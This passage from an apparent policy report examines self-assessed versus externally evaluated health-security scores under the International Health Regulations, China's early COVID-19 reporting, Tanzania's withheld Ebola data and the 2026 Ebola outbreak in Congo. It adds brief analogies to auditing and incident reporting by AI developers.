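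Self-scores fell much more when SPAR was introduced. In the figures from Kandel and colleagues, the average self-score fell by about 22 points between 2017 and 2018, while the average outside score fell by about 3. The loss of partial credit would produce such a drop even if every official had answered honestly in both years. SPAR's levels are also more specific, which leaves less room for interpretation. The change in rules is the best explanation for most of the narrowing of the gap between self-scores and outside scores, though no study has measured its effect directly by scoring the same countries on both forms in the same year.

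A change in the countries compared could explain a little more. The small fall in the outside average suggests that the 2018 group was slightly weaker or that a revised JEE, also introduced in 2018, was slightly stricter. Neither is likely to explain a 22-point fall in only the self-assessed average. The sample is a bigger problem for the long-term trend. Most of the 93 states in the 2026 study appear only once, so the 52 evaluations at the start come largely from different countries than the 22 at the end.

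Copying is harder to rule out. JEE reports are public, and a government that has received one can enter similar scores on its next annual self-assessment form. As of 2024, WHO sent out the form in August and accepted responses until the end of the following February, so a state that hosted an outside team in the spring would know its JEE scores before it completed that year's self-assessment. *Joint External Evaluation*, a leaflet that promotes the reviews, lists better annual self-assessments among their benefits. But the scores would look the same whether officials now understood the standard, which would be a real improvement, or had only copied the outside team's marks, in which case the self-assessment would add no new information.

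### How far states inflated their reports

Some of the old self-reports are hard to believe. Tsai and Turbat mention countries with few civil liberties that gave themselves 100 on more than 80% of the items year after year, despite low development and few doctors and nurses. They do not name or count these countries. Deliberate inflation is a plausible explanation, but the average gap cannot show how common it was because it also reflects different definitions and scales.

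Ordinary mistakes could also raise a score. Kandel and colleagues suggest that some officials filled in the questionnaire without consulting other ministries, so a health ministry may have had to guess about radiation emergencies or food safety. Bishowkarma and colleagues think a government may count a capacity as present because it exists on paper, while outside reviewers check whether it works to an international standard.

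The outside score is also imperfect. It depends on who is on the review team, and Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists. Whether either score predicted how well countries handled an actual epidemic is a separate question. The newer self-scores are still a useful guide to how countries compare, because they rank countries in much the same order as the outside reviews do. Agreement was weakest for countries with average scores between 40% and 80%. A government that gives itself 30% is therefore probably right that it has serious gaps, but a self-score of 60% is less certain.

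WHO could learn more from self-assessments and outside reviews if states had to submit their annual scores before the outside team arrived, and if both used identically worded indicators. A state could not then copy the team's scores, and any remaining gap between the two would be easier to interpret. The same sequence would work for AI developers' reports on their own safeguards.

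## Which countries accepted outside evaluation, and what the scores predicted

More than 100 countries have hosted a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), but rich countries have been less willing than poor ones. Countries with more wealth and better general health tend to score higher. Whether the scores predict how well a country will cope with an epidemic is much less certain, and the evidence from COVID-19 is discouraging.

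### From invitation to action plan

A JEE starts with a request from the state. Laos has requested two, one held in 2017 and the other on 17–21 March 2025. The report on the second, WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025), thanks the country for volunteering.

National officials first score their own country on each indicator and collect documents to support the scores. This took up to six months in Cameroon in 2017.

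According to WHO, Gina Samaan, its emergencies director for the Western Pacific, and Henk Ormel, an independent expert from the Netherlands, led the outside team in Laos. The other experts came from Australia, Canada, Nepal, New Zealand, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The team worked through 19 technical areas with the health minister and specialists from several parts of government.

The outside experts and the host government have to agree on the scores. In Vanuatu in June 2025, 11 outside experts spent the week in discussions and site visits before reaching a consensus with their hosts, according to WHO's report on that mission. A government can therefore contest a low score before it becomes final, which may make some scores higher than the experts would have given on their own.

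The team also recommends priority actions. It advised Laos to improve coordination across government, train and better distribute health security staff, and spend more of its own money on core capacities. WHO published the report on 18 November 2025, eight months after the visit. WHO took just over a year to publish the equivalent report on the Philippines, which was evaluated in November 2024.

Countries are meant to use the recommendations in a national action plan for health security, which sets out several years of work and its cost. According to WHO's *Health Emergency Preparedness* (2026), WHO helped 22 countries write or update such plans in 2025. WHO also sent a mission to Laos in February 2019 to record what the country had done since its first evaluation. The mission produced WHO's *Documenting Progress Following the Joint External Evaluation (JEE)* (2019).

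### Why review stayed voluntary

No article of the Regulations lets WHO send evaluators into a country uninvited. Burci, Chabert and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and Compliance in International Law*, note that on-site checks in global health require the state's explicit consent. Arms control is stricter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, which cannot refuse.

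Burci and colleagues also describe a "compliance trilemma", in which an agreement can usually have only two of wide membership, ambitious duties and high compliance. The Regulations have wide membership and ambitious duties. Compulsory inspections might have improved compliance, but would probably have led some governments to object to the whole text. The trilemma is only a tendency, since nearly every state belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires inspections.

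An October 2023 draft of the pandemic agreement, a separate treaty then being negotiated at WHO, would have gone further by requiring its parties to set up a global peer review by the end of 2026, according to WHO (2024).

The European Union already has a compulsory system. Under a 2022 regulation, its disease-control agency is to assess every member's preparedness every three years (Goniewicz, van der Wal and colleagues, 2026, *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*). The first cycle began in 2024, and the agency has published a summary of the first 15 assessments. Unlike WHO's members as a whole, EU members were already used to shared laws and shared enforcement.

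### Who volunteered

Most of the early volunteers were countries in Africa and the Middle East. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* (Gupta, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) found published results for 55 countries by March 2018. Of these, 69% were low-income or lower-middle-income, compared with 43% of all WHO members.

| WHO region | Evaluated by March 2018 | Not evaluated | Share evaluated |
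|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean | 13 | 9 | 59% |
| Africa | 23 | 24 | 49% |
| South-East Asia | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 22 | 19% |
| Europe and the Americas | 9 | 78 | 10% |

Within each region, the countries that volunteered for outside evaluation looked much like those that did not. Gupta and colleagues compared them on seven measures, including income, life expectancy and numbers of health workers, and found only two significant differences. In Africa, the countries that volunteered had larger populations, and in the Western Pacific, they spent less on public health.

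The United States was the only country in the Americas with published results at that point, so Brazil, Canada and Mexico had none. The United States and Qatar were also among the first countries to accept a visit, in May 2016, according to WHO's *Joint External Evaluation (JEE)*. Both hosted a second team in 2024. The second American visit ended that September, four months before the US government gave notice that it would leave WHO. South Korea, another rich country, hosted a team in August 2025, according to WHO's online list, *Joint External Evaluation*.

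The Western Pacific has since caught up. By January 2025, 21 of its countries had hosted an evaluation and three of those had hosted a second, according to a Philippine health department notice in The Voice Newsweekly's *DOH Advisory* (2025). Laos became the fourth country to complete a second evaluation.

The Global Health Security Agenda's *Progress to the GHSA 2028 Target* says only that more than 100 countries worldwide have completed an evaluation, which would leave fewer than 96 States Parties without one. Visits have continued steadily since the COVID-19 pandemic. At least 26 countries hosted one in 2023, judging by WHO's regional summaries and its online list. Another 21 did so in 2024, according to WHO's *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025), and there were 20 evaluations in 2025. These totals include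 both first and second evaluations. In 2023, for example, Syria and Yemen had their first, while Iraq and Pakistan had their second.

Money probably explains part of why poorer countries accepted outside evaluation more often than rich ones. A poor country can use an outside team's findings to support a request for aid. WHO reports that more than 40 countries used its preparedness benchmarks to plan, cost or write proposals in connection with the Pandemic Fund, an international fund for preparedness. A rich country pays for its own laboratories, so it gains less from a visit, which may also embarrass it. Frontier AI developers are in much the same position as rich countries, so a voluntary audit scheme would need to offer them something other than aid, such as easier access to government contracts.

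### States reviewing one another

WHO has also been testing the Universal Health and Preparedness Review, a more political kind of review in which governments question each other. WHO's Director-General announced it in November 2020. A country first assesses itself, a high-level mission follows, and other states then discuss the resulting report, according to *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security*. Iraq went through the national stage between December 2021 and March 2022. The Central African Republic, Portugal, Sierra Leone and Thailand also tried it.

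The first global session of the Universal Health and Preparedness Review took place in Geneva on 13–14 February 2024. Chungong (2024), in *Update on Universal Health and Preparedness Review (UHPR)*, reports that more than 180 people took part, online or in person. The session reviewed the Central African Republic, Portugal and Thailand, with Cameroon, Luxembourg and Sierra Leone on the panel. All three panel members had piloted the review or were about to, so they had some reason to be gentle. Chungong praised the session's "fruitful and transparent dialogue", but she ran the WHO department in charge of preparedness.

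The review is still small and voluntary. In January 2024 WHO's Executive Board asked for the pilot phase to continue, and by May 2025 WHO counted 11 countries that had carried out assessments.

### What the scores tracked before COVID-19

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether countries with higher JEE scores had better health. They combined each country's results in the 19 technical areas into one index, then compared how countries ranked on the index with how they ranked on several national statistics. A correlation of −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

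| National statistic | Correlation, all 55 countries | Correlation, 23 African countries |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Deaths of children under five | −0.87 | −0.59 |
| Burden of communicable disease | −0.83 | −0.17 |
| Income per person | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Density of health workers | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Public health spending as a share of GDP | 0.36 | 0.10 |

They concluded that the JEE is probably an accurate measure of the capacities that the Regulations require. The figures for all 55 countries only weakly support this, because they do not adjust for income. Rich countries have longer lives, fewer child deaths and better laboratories, so almost any measure of national development would correlate with life expectancy about as well. Some of the health data, such as the 2015 disease burden figures, also predate the evaluations, so they can show that scores and health are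 correlated but not that the scores predicted anything.

The African results are more informative because income had little relation to scores in those countries. Only child mortality had a statistically significant link with scores. That link is hard to attribute to wealth, but a competent health ministry could produce both low child mortality and high scores even if the capacities being scored saved few children. A smaller group of more similar countries would also tend to show somewhat weaker correlations.

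A study of the Eastern Mediterranean by Samhouri, Ijaz and colleagues found that countries with better health financing, service coverage and general health usually had higher JEE scores. Teenage births, newborn deaths and primary school enrolment were among the factors most closely tied to the overall score. Primary schooling does little to help a laboratory identify a virus, so this too suggests that the score partly measures how well a country works in general.

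### The test against COVID-19

Goniewicz and colleagues cite an exploratory analysis of 177 countries that compared pandemic-preparedness indices with COVID-19 infection rates and infection-fatality ratios (the share of infected people who died). The analysis standardised both outcomes to make countries more comparable and found no meaningful association with the indices. This result is about preparedness indices in general, so it counts against the JEE only to the extent that the JEE resembles the others. In the best-known individual case, the United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index and then recorded more than a million COVID-19 deaths.

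Defenders of such scores can answer that raw death counts are a poor test. COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people, and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. Suppose a virus kills 1 in 1,000 infected people under 65 and 50 in 1,000 of those over 65. If everyone is equally likely to catch it, a country with 20% of its people over 65 would lose

(0.80 × 1) + (0.20 × 50) = 10.8 people per 1,000 infections,

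while a country with 3% over 65 would lose about 2.5. The older country has more than four times the death rate even though both responded equally well. If the younger country also recorded only half of its deaths, the gap in the official figures would be almost ninefold. Early in the pandemic, when tests were scarce, countries with good laboratories also found more of their cases, which made them look worse.

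Standardising the figures should remove some of this distortion, so the 177-country result is harder to dismiss than a ranking of official death tolls. But researchers have to estimate the infections and deaths a country missed, and those estimates are least certain where testing and death records are poorest. Adjusting for income can also remove part of the benefit researchers are trying to measure, if rich countries did better because they could afford laboratories and trained staff.

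Political decisions are a more difficult problem, because a government can have excellent disease surveillance and still act late or lose the public's cooperation. Razavi and colleagues point out that the JEE and the annual self-assessment do not fully capture political engagement or the resilience of the health system. They add that a score describes a single moment, and a country can expand its capacity quickly once an emergency starts. So a score could be accurate and yet fail to predict deaths. That still makes it a poor forecast, because it leaves out the government's behaviour, which matters a great deal.

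Response speed would be a fairer test of the scores than pandemic deaths, because the core capacities are mainly meant to detect outbreaks early and stop them from spreading. The 7-1-7 standard used by health agencies allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. In 2025 WHO looked at whether it could reconstruct these times for past outbreaks in 17 African countries. If countries with higher scores turned out to be faster, the scores would have some predictive value, which could easily be hidden in death totals from a pandemic lasting several years.

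### What a visit adds

An evaluation also identifies specific weaknesses, which is useful whether or not the total score predicts anything. In the first 55 countries, the median score was below level 4, "demonstrated capacity", on 43 of the 48 indicators. The lowest medians were for careful use of antibiotics, tracking of drug-resistant infections, and biosecurity. Countries did best on vaccine delivery, laboratory tests for priority diseases, and watching for unusual patterns of symptoms. Health ministers and donors can use these results, which an average would hide, to decide what to fund. In WHO's *Timor-Leste successfully concludes second Joint External Evaluation of health security systems*, Karen Sliter, who led the 2024 team there, said that "scores alone don't improve health security" and that the priority actions deserved more attention.

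There is less evidence that countries improve as a result. The Global Health Security Agenda counts countries that reach level 4 in at least five technical areas, and its total rose from 32 in 2017 to 58 in 2023. But only the starting scores come from outside teams. The Agenda updates them each year from governments' self-assessments and the Global Health Security Index, so the rise does not mean that outside teams returned and found better capacities. Countries also choose when to invite a second team, and may wait until they have progress to show.

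Visiting evaluators could learn more by asking to see arrangements in use. Goniewicz and colleagues reviewed 35 public documents on European health security and found more evidence of policies and established mechanisms than of completed exercises or use in real emergencies. An outside reviewer of an AI company could easily end up with mostly written procedures too. If the reviewer's report names specific weaknesses, such as a monitoring system that missed a staged incident, the next reviewer can check for them.

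## The first reports of COVID-19 from Wuhan

COVID-19 also tested the duty to report outbreaks. WHO first learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019, but not through a notification from China. China answered WHO's formal verification request the day it arrived, but took nine more days to release the virus's genome and withheld much of what it knew about how the disease spread.

No arbitrator has ruled on China's conduct under the Regulations, so the last column below gives judgements based on their text and the published evidence.

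| Step | Duty | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors report unusual pneumonia, late December | Detect unusual illness and pass the information up | Met |
| China briefs WHO, 3 January | Notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event | Arguable |
| China replies to WHO's questions, 3 January | Answer a verification request within 24 hours | Met, counting from the formal request |
| WHO alerts all states, 5 January | Pass on information that other states need | Met |
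| Genome becomes public, 11 January | Keep sending timely laboratory results | Probably breached |
| China confirms spread between people, 20 January | Keep sending timely, accurate and detailed information | Probably breached |
| WHO declares an emergency, 30 January | Decide after taking expert advice; no deadline | Arguable |

### How WHO found out

On 24 December doctors in Wuhan sent a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory because the usual treatments were not working. Two days later a woman who had been to the city's Huanan Seafood Market received treatment for similar symptoms. Her husband and son had not been to the market, but their chest scans showed the same pattern. These details come from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of a review that WHO's members requested.

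By 27 December, the company Vision Medicals had pieced together most of the genome of a new virus that resembled SARS, and it alerted Wuhan officials, according to an Associated Press (AP) investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). A hospital also reported several cases to a district disease-control centre on 27 December, according to a Chinese government white paper summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*. Local doctors had therefore done what the Regulations expect of them.

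On 30 December the Wuhan health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* records that the notices leaked online and that Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, and other medical workers discussed the cases in chat groups. A Chinese business publication reported on one of the notices the next morning.

The news then reached WHO by three routes. Taiwan's disease-control agency saw the media reports and emailed WHO to ask about them. ProMED, an online service that circulates outbreak news, posted a machine translation of the article, and WHO's monitoring system picked it up. WHO's China office found a bulletin on the Wuhan commission's website that described 27 cases.

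In its first public account, published in April 2020, WHO (2020) wrote that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cluster, without saying to whom. In a fuller timeline published in June, WHO credited the alert to its own China office, not to China (Medical Xpress, 2020). Under the Regulations, a country must notify WHO through its national focal point, so a bulletin on a city's website does not count as notification.

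### Whether China reported on time

Whether China notified WHO on time depends on when national officials learned of the cases, which remains unclear. The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* records that a national inspection team arrived in Wuhan on 31 December. If Beijing first heard of the cluster that day, it had 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to notify WHO, so the deadline was 3 January, the day China's National Health Commission briefed WHO on 44 cases. But if the warnings of 27 December reached Beijing the same day, the deadline was 30 December and China missed it.

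WHO's day-by-day record (WHO, 2020) lists a request to China for information on 1 January and another, with an offer of help, on 2 January. The Independent Panel dates the formal verification request, made under Article 10 of the Regulations, to 3 January. China's briefing therefore met the 24-hour limit for the formal request, but came about two days after WHO first asked for information.

This was much faster than in the SARS outbreak, which China failed to report for more than two months, as Just Security points out. WHO was also quick, mentioning the cluster on Twitter on 4 January. A day later it alerted all governments and published its first bulletin on the outbreak.

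### Nine days without the genome

By 2 January a team led by Shi Zhengli at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the virus's genome, but the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Two other government laboratories had the sequence by 5 January, as did Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai. Zhang published his sequence on a website for virologists on 11 January, and the government laboratories released theirs the next day.

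Officials later said that the ban was meant to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to let four state laboratories confirm the result. The first reason could justify controls on samples, but not on sequence data, which cannot infect anyone. The second could justify a short wait, but it does not explain why the sequence stayed unpublished for six days after several laboratories had it.

Article 6 of the Regulations requires a state that has notified WHO of an event to keep sending laboratory results and other information that is "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed". According to the AP investigation, WHO officials complained privately that China was stalling even though it was "technically" meeting its obligations. A genetic sequence is a laboratory result, and a nine-day delay in sharing it is hard to call timely when the limit for the first report is 24 hours. China could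 argue that the article does not mention sequences, and that WHO knew by 9 January that the cause was a new coronavirus.

The delay had practical costs. Scientists in Thailand found a coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Thailand confirmed the case on 13 January, two days after Zhang's publication. Meanwhile the outbreak was growing fast. Later Chinese data suggest that it became 100 to 200 times larger between 2 and 30 January. If it grew at a steady rate over those 28 days, then in nine days it grew by a factor of between

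100<sup>9/28</sup> ≈ 4.4 and 200<sup>9/28</sup> ≈ 5.5.

Earlier publication would not have prevented all of that growth, but it would have let laboratories abroad start work on tests sooner.

### What officials knew about spread between people

In early January, WHO most needed to know whether people were infecting one another. Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, told colleagues in one internal meeting, "We're going on very minimal information." *China Confronts COVID-19* (Kang, 2021), a collection of AP's investigations, quotes recordings of such meetings and describes internal Chinese documents.

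According to these documents, China's national disease-control centre registered no new cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January, although hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere. To confirm a case, Wuhan's doctors needed a positive test and then had to send a sample to Beijing for sequencing. They also had to consult their supervisors before reporting anything higher up. On 2 January, national television had reported that eight doctors had been punished for "rumor-mongering", and the next day police reprimanded Li Wenliang.

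Evidence also came from the southern city of Shenzhen, where a team led by the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed the virus on 12 January in six members of a family of seven. Yuen said he told disease-control offices at every level, but the national figures did not include these patients.

A memo of a confidential teleconference on 14 January is the clearest sign that leaders knew more than they disclosed. Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials that the epidemic was "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003". According to the memo, human-to-human transmission was "possible" and every region had to prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January the national disease-control centre began its highest-level emergency response without announcing it. The same day, Li Qun, the head of its emergency centre, told state television that the risk of sustained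 transmission between people was low.

The memo came from an anonymous source, but AP confirmed its contents with two other people, and the National Health Commission acknowledged that the teleconference took place.

WHO's own statements about transmission that week were close to Ma's. At a press briefing on 14 January it said that limited spread between people was "certainly possible", though it also tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of it. WHO lacked the patient data to judge for itself, and does not seem to have known how alarmed Chinese officials were. The Independent Panel records that China gave WHO a more complete list of cases on 16 January. AP reports that WHO did not get detailed patient data until at least late January. Both accounts can be true if the list left out much of the clinical detail.

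On 20 January Chinese experts announced on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. AP cites estimates that more than 3,000 people had caught it in the six days since the teleconference. Kang also mentions a study that found a public warning and restrictions a week earlier could have cut cases by up to two-thirds. This upper limit is based on the assumption that people would have changed their behaviour at once.

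### Two rounds of the emergency committee

WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, convened an emergency committee of 15 independent experts on 22 January to advise on whether the outbreak was a PHEIC. The committee could not reach a conclusion with the information it had, and Tedros asked it to continue the next day, when its members split evenly. Several thought there was still too little information for a yes-or-no decision with no intermediate level of warning.

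WHO's Emergency Committee met again on 30 January and advised that the outbreak was now a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Tedros declared a PHEIC the same day, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China and signs of local transmission in four of them. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. WHO did not clearly breach a duty by waiting, because the Regulations set no deadline for the decision. Fuller data from China might have settled the committee's vote a week earlier, though this is impossible to confirm.

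A faster declaration might also have achieved little, because most governments did not act forcefully even after the declaration on 30 January. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month".

### China's account and the argument from uncertainty

China rejects the charge of concealment. The National Health Commission said it had published information in an "open, transparent, responsible and timely manner", and the Chinese government has repeatedly said that it reported the outbreak to WHO immediately. A foreign ministry spokesman called accusations of a lack of openness "unfair". The white paper correctly says that the commission shared the genome with WHO, but it omits the ban on publication.

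Uncertainty about the disease is a better defence. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the companion report by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, stresses the "radical uncertainty" that surrounds any new disease. Later studies linked only 55% to 66% of the early confirmed cases to the seafood market, but the first expert teams from Beijing looked mainly for people who had been there and had severe pneumonia. They therefore missed milder cases and cases with no link to the market, which could have shown them that the virus was spreading between people.

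Some outside experts were sympathetic. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, warned that officials who raise an alarm too early can lose the public's trust. Ray Yip, who once ran the US disease-control agency's office in China, said that waiting until 20 January was "not an unreasonable delay", because the government was already acting in private.

National leaders may not have known everything that local officials knew. Wuhan's mayor at the time, Zhou Xianwang, said he could disclose information only with authorisation from above. Gaps in what they knew might make leaders in Beijing less to blame personally, but the duty to inform WHO falls on the state as a whole, which is responsible for its own reporting chain.

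Uncertainty about a virus can excuse a government for reaching a conclusion late, but not for sharing data late. A government that doesn't know whether a virus spreads between people can still send WHO its genetic sequence, the list of patients and the number of sick nurses, and say that it is unsure what they mean. With that data, scientists elsewhere could have helped work out whether the virus was spreading between people.

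### WHO's public praise and private complaints

Throughout January WHO praised China's openness while WHO staff complained about the lack of information. Gauden Galea, WHO's top official in China, said in one meeting that the government was sharing news with them "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Michael Ryan, WHO's emergencies chief, wanted to press China harder and worried that people would blame WHO if the outbreak became serious. Yet after visiting Beijing in late January, Tedros said the world owed China "respect and gratitude".

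The recordings suggest that WHO officials praised the Chinese government to get more information from it, and that they feared losing access or getting Chinese scientists into trouble. WHO cannot enter a country without permission, so it had little other leverage. The recordings do not support President Trump's accusation that WHO colluded with China.

WHO's public praise of China had some success. On 28 January President Xi Jinping agreed to let in an international team, which began work on 16 February. But the praise may also have misled other governments, which had no other neutral source on whether China was being open. Because WHO did not try more critical public statements, nobody can say whether they would have warned other governments sooner or led China to withhold the limited information it was sharing.

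WHO could have described the gaps publicly without accusing China of bad faith, for example by announcing that it had asked for patient data on a certain date and had not yet received them. The Independent Panel suggested that WHO could also have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise, which would not have required an accusation either.

### Where the 2021 reviews differed

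One of the two major reviews published in 2021 came from a Review Committee of experts that WHO had appointed under the Regulations. The World Federation of Public Health Associations' *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) summarises the committee's view that states needed to follow their existing duties more than they needed new levels of alert.

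The Independent Panel put more of the blame on the rules. It called the Regulations "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action, and said their confidentiality and verification steps were too slow for a respiratory virus. Its companion report added that some duties to share information were too vague.

The Panel said that it did not intend to assign blame, but its interim report in January 2021 had been more direct. In it, the Panel found that Chinese authorities could have applied health measures "more forcefully" (quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*) and that there had been potential to act on early signs "more rapidly" (reported in The Journal, 2021).

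The events in Wuhan give each review some support. A better text of the Regulations might have avoided the all-or-nothing vote of 23 January. It would not have made the National Health Commission release the genome, although a clause setting a deadline for sharing genetic sequences would have made the delay harder to defend.

### The missing data on origins

The dispute over information continued long after the emergency. In 2021 WHO set up a scientific advisory group, SAGO, to study where new pathogens come from. Its 27 members published their report on COVID-19 in June 2025. They concluded that the available evidence pointed to the virus passing from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. But they lacked much of the information they needed to assess every hypothesis.

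WHO (2025) lists what it had requested from China but not received: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information on research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. Tedros said that all hypotheses, including a laboratory leak, had to remain under consideration.

China did release some data. According to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, data that China's disease-control centre released in 2023 gave further evidence that animals which can catch the virus had been at the market. Other governments also withheld information. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports that WHO had asked them for their intelligence reports on the virus's origins and had not seen those either.

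Article 6 requires states to report the source of a risk, which arguably covers at least the early sequences and the market records. But it sets no end date and gives WHO no power to demand a file. Scientists inside China could not easily supply the missing information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), carrying another AP investigation, reports that officials closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus as early as 6 January 2020, and later barred researchers from leaving the country.

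### Evidence and other channels

A government can report an outbreak roughly on time and still withhold the information others need to respond. In the first weeks of the outbreak, much of the important news reached the world through channels the Chinese government did not control. Leaked notices and a press report alerted WHO, Zhang published the genome without waiting for the authorities, and AP found that the case in Thailand prompted Beijing to search for patients nationwide.

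The press could reveal that a cluster existed, but only hospital records could show how easily the virus spread. A reporting system therefore needs both a duty to hand over evidence and channels that bypass the party making the report. It must also protect the people who use those channels, as the treatment of Wuhan's doctors shows.

Rules on AI incidents could fail in the same way. A frontier developer could report to a regulator on time that a model had caused serious harm, but omit the logs that show what the model did and whether it could do it again. The rules should require the developer to preserve those logs and hand them over by a fixed date, even if its investigation is unfinished. Employees and outside researchers should be able to send evidence directly to the regulator without risking their jobs or access. Some logs will contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker,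 so the regulator would need a secure way to receive them.

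## Reports withheld in Tanzania and an outbreak unseen in Congo

In September 2019 Tanzania's government refused to give WHO details about patients with suspected Ebola. In 2026 an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo spread for weeks before anyone recognised it. WHO lacked information it needed in both cases, but only Tanzania's government was withholding it.

### Tanzania's answers in 2019

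On 10 September 2019, WHO received unofficial reports that someone with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city. It immediately asked the national focal point to verify them, according to a WHO text quoted in Global & Disaster Medicine's *The WHO is getting nervous about Ebola in Tanzania*. The next day WHO heard, again unofficially, that the national laboratory had found Ebola in the patient's sample. It also heard of a suspected patient in the northern city of Mwanza, who later tested negative, and of a 27-year-old in a Dar es Salaam hospital whose results were unknown. The reports were plausible because an Ebola epidemic in neighbouring Congo had by then killed more than 2,100 people.

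WHO's first public statement, issued on 12 September, was WHO Africa's *WHO deploys technical team to Tanzania* (2019). It mentioned only a rumour about a death from an unknown illness. Two days later the Tanzanian government formally told WHO that the country had no Ebola cases. WHO Africa's *Tanzanian authorities inform WHO they have no cases of Ebola* (2019) pointed out that the government did not say what else might have made the patients ill. The government also told WHO that it was not considering a second round of tests to confirm the results, a step WHO routinely recommends.

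On 19 September WHO heard that a contact of the dead patient was ill in hospital and sent another formal request. The focal point replied the same day that Tanzania had no Ebola cases and no suspected patients in any hospital. The reply met the 24-hour limit, but according to a WHO notice reposted by Simpet Group, clinical data, the results of investigations, information on possible contacts, and any tests for other diseases were still missing.

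WHO published its complaint on 21 September. CIDRAP's *WHO pushes Tanzania on suspected Ebola cases* described the statement as unusual and as implying that Tanzania had broken the Regulations by withholding information. WHO rated the risk as high for both Tanzania and the region, because the suspected patients had travelled widely and there might be undetected chains of infection. The US health secretary, Alex Azar, also urged Tanzania to share its laboratory results. WHO still lacked the information later that month, according to UN News' *Tanzania urged to provide more information on suspected Ebola case*.

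WHO never confirmed a case of Ebola in Tanzania, so the denial may have been true. But the duty to answer a verification request includes sending the available information, and if the tests were negative, the laboratory records would have supported the government's denial. Lack of capacity is a weak excuse, because WHO was asking mainly for records that hospitals and laboratories would normally keep. Tanzania had also been preparing for Ebola since May 2018, with a treatment centre, an emergency operations centre and three trained response teams.

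In the complaint, WHO made the kind of factual public statement that it avoided making about China four months later. WHO did not get the records quickly, but neighbouring countries learned what it did not know. We cannot tell from one case how a more powerful government would have reacted.

### Marburg in 2025

In January 2025 Tanzania's government denied another outbreak and then reversed itself. WHO received reports on 10 January of suspected Marburg, a disease similar to Ebola, in the north-western region of Kagera. On 14 January it announced nine suspected cases, eight of them fatal. The health minister responded that all samples tested by 15 January were negative. On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan, appearing with Tedros, WHO's Director-General, announced a confirmed case. The outbreak killed ten people in all.

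The minister's statement could have been honest, since a test can miss an infection and laboratories may not have samples from people who died early on. The government had also openly reported a Marburg outbreak in the same region in March 2023, so it did not always deny outbreaks. But negative samples do not rule out an outbreak when eight people have died with similar symptoms.

### How Ebola went unseen in Ituri

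On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Congo's north-eastern province of Ituri. Four health workers there had died within four days. On 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola. Congo's health ministry declared an outbreak the same day, according to WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Uganda confirmed two cases on 15 and 16 May in travellers from Congo who had no apparent link to each other.

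By 16 May Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, one of several signs that the outbreak could be much larger than the reported figures. *WHO Declares DRC Ebola Outbreak a Public Health Emergency* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, said a "four-week detection delay" had let the virus spread unchecked. Anaïs Legand, a WHO specialist in dangerous viruses, said on 20 May that the outbreak had probably started "a couple of months ago". Counting back four weeks from the laboratory result gives mid-April, while Legand's estimate gives about mid-March.

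*Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* (Anderson, 2026) gives WHO officials' explanations for the delay. The early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in the region, so health workers may have treated patients for those diseases. The usual Ebola test is designed for the more common Zaire strain and failed to detect Bundibugyo virus. Only the Kinshasa laboratory could identify it, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to get there. Fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people, including health workers.

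These officials had some incentive to blame circumstances, because the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said WHO was "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that WHO supports national surveillance but does not replace it. WHO had known of an unexplained illness for ten days before the laboratory result, but most of the delay came before the alert. Tedros would not say whether cuts in US funding had contributed, and Legand said the problem was the type of test, not the supply. The explanations are also consistent with events in Guinea in 2014, when a medical team mistook Ebola for cholera.

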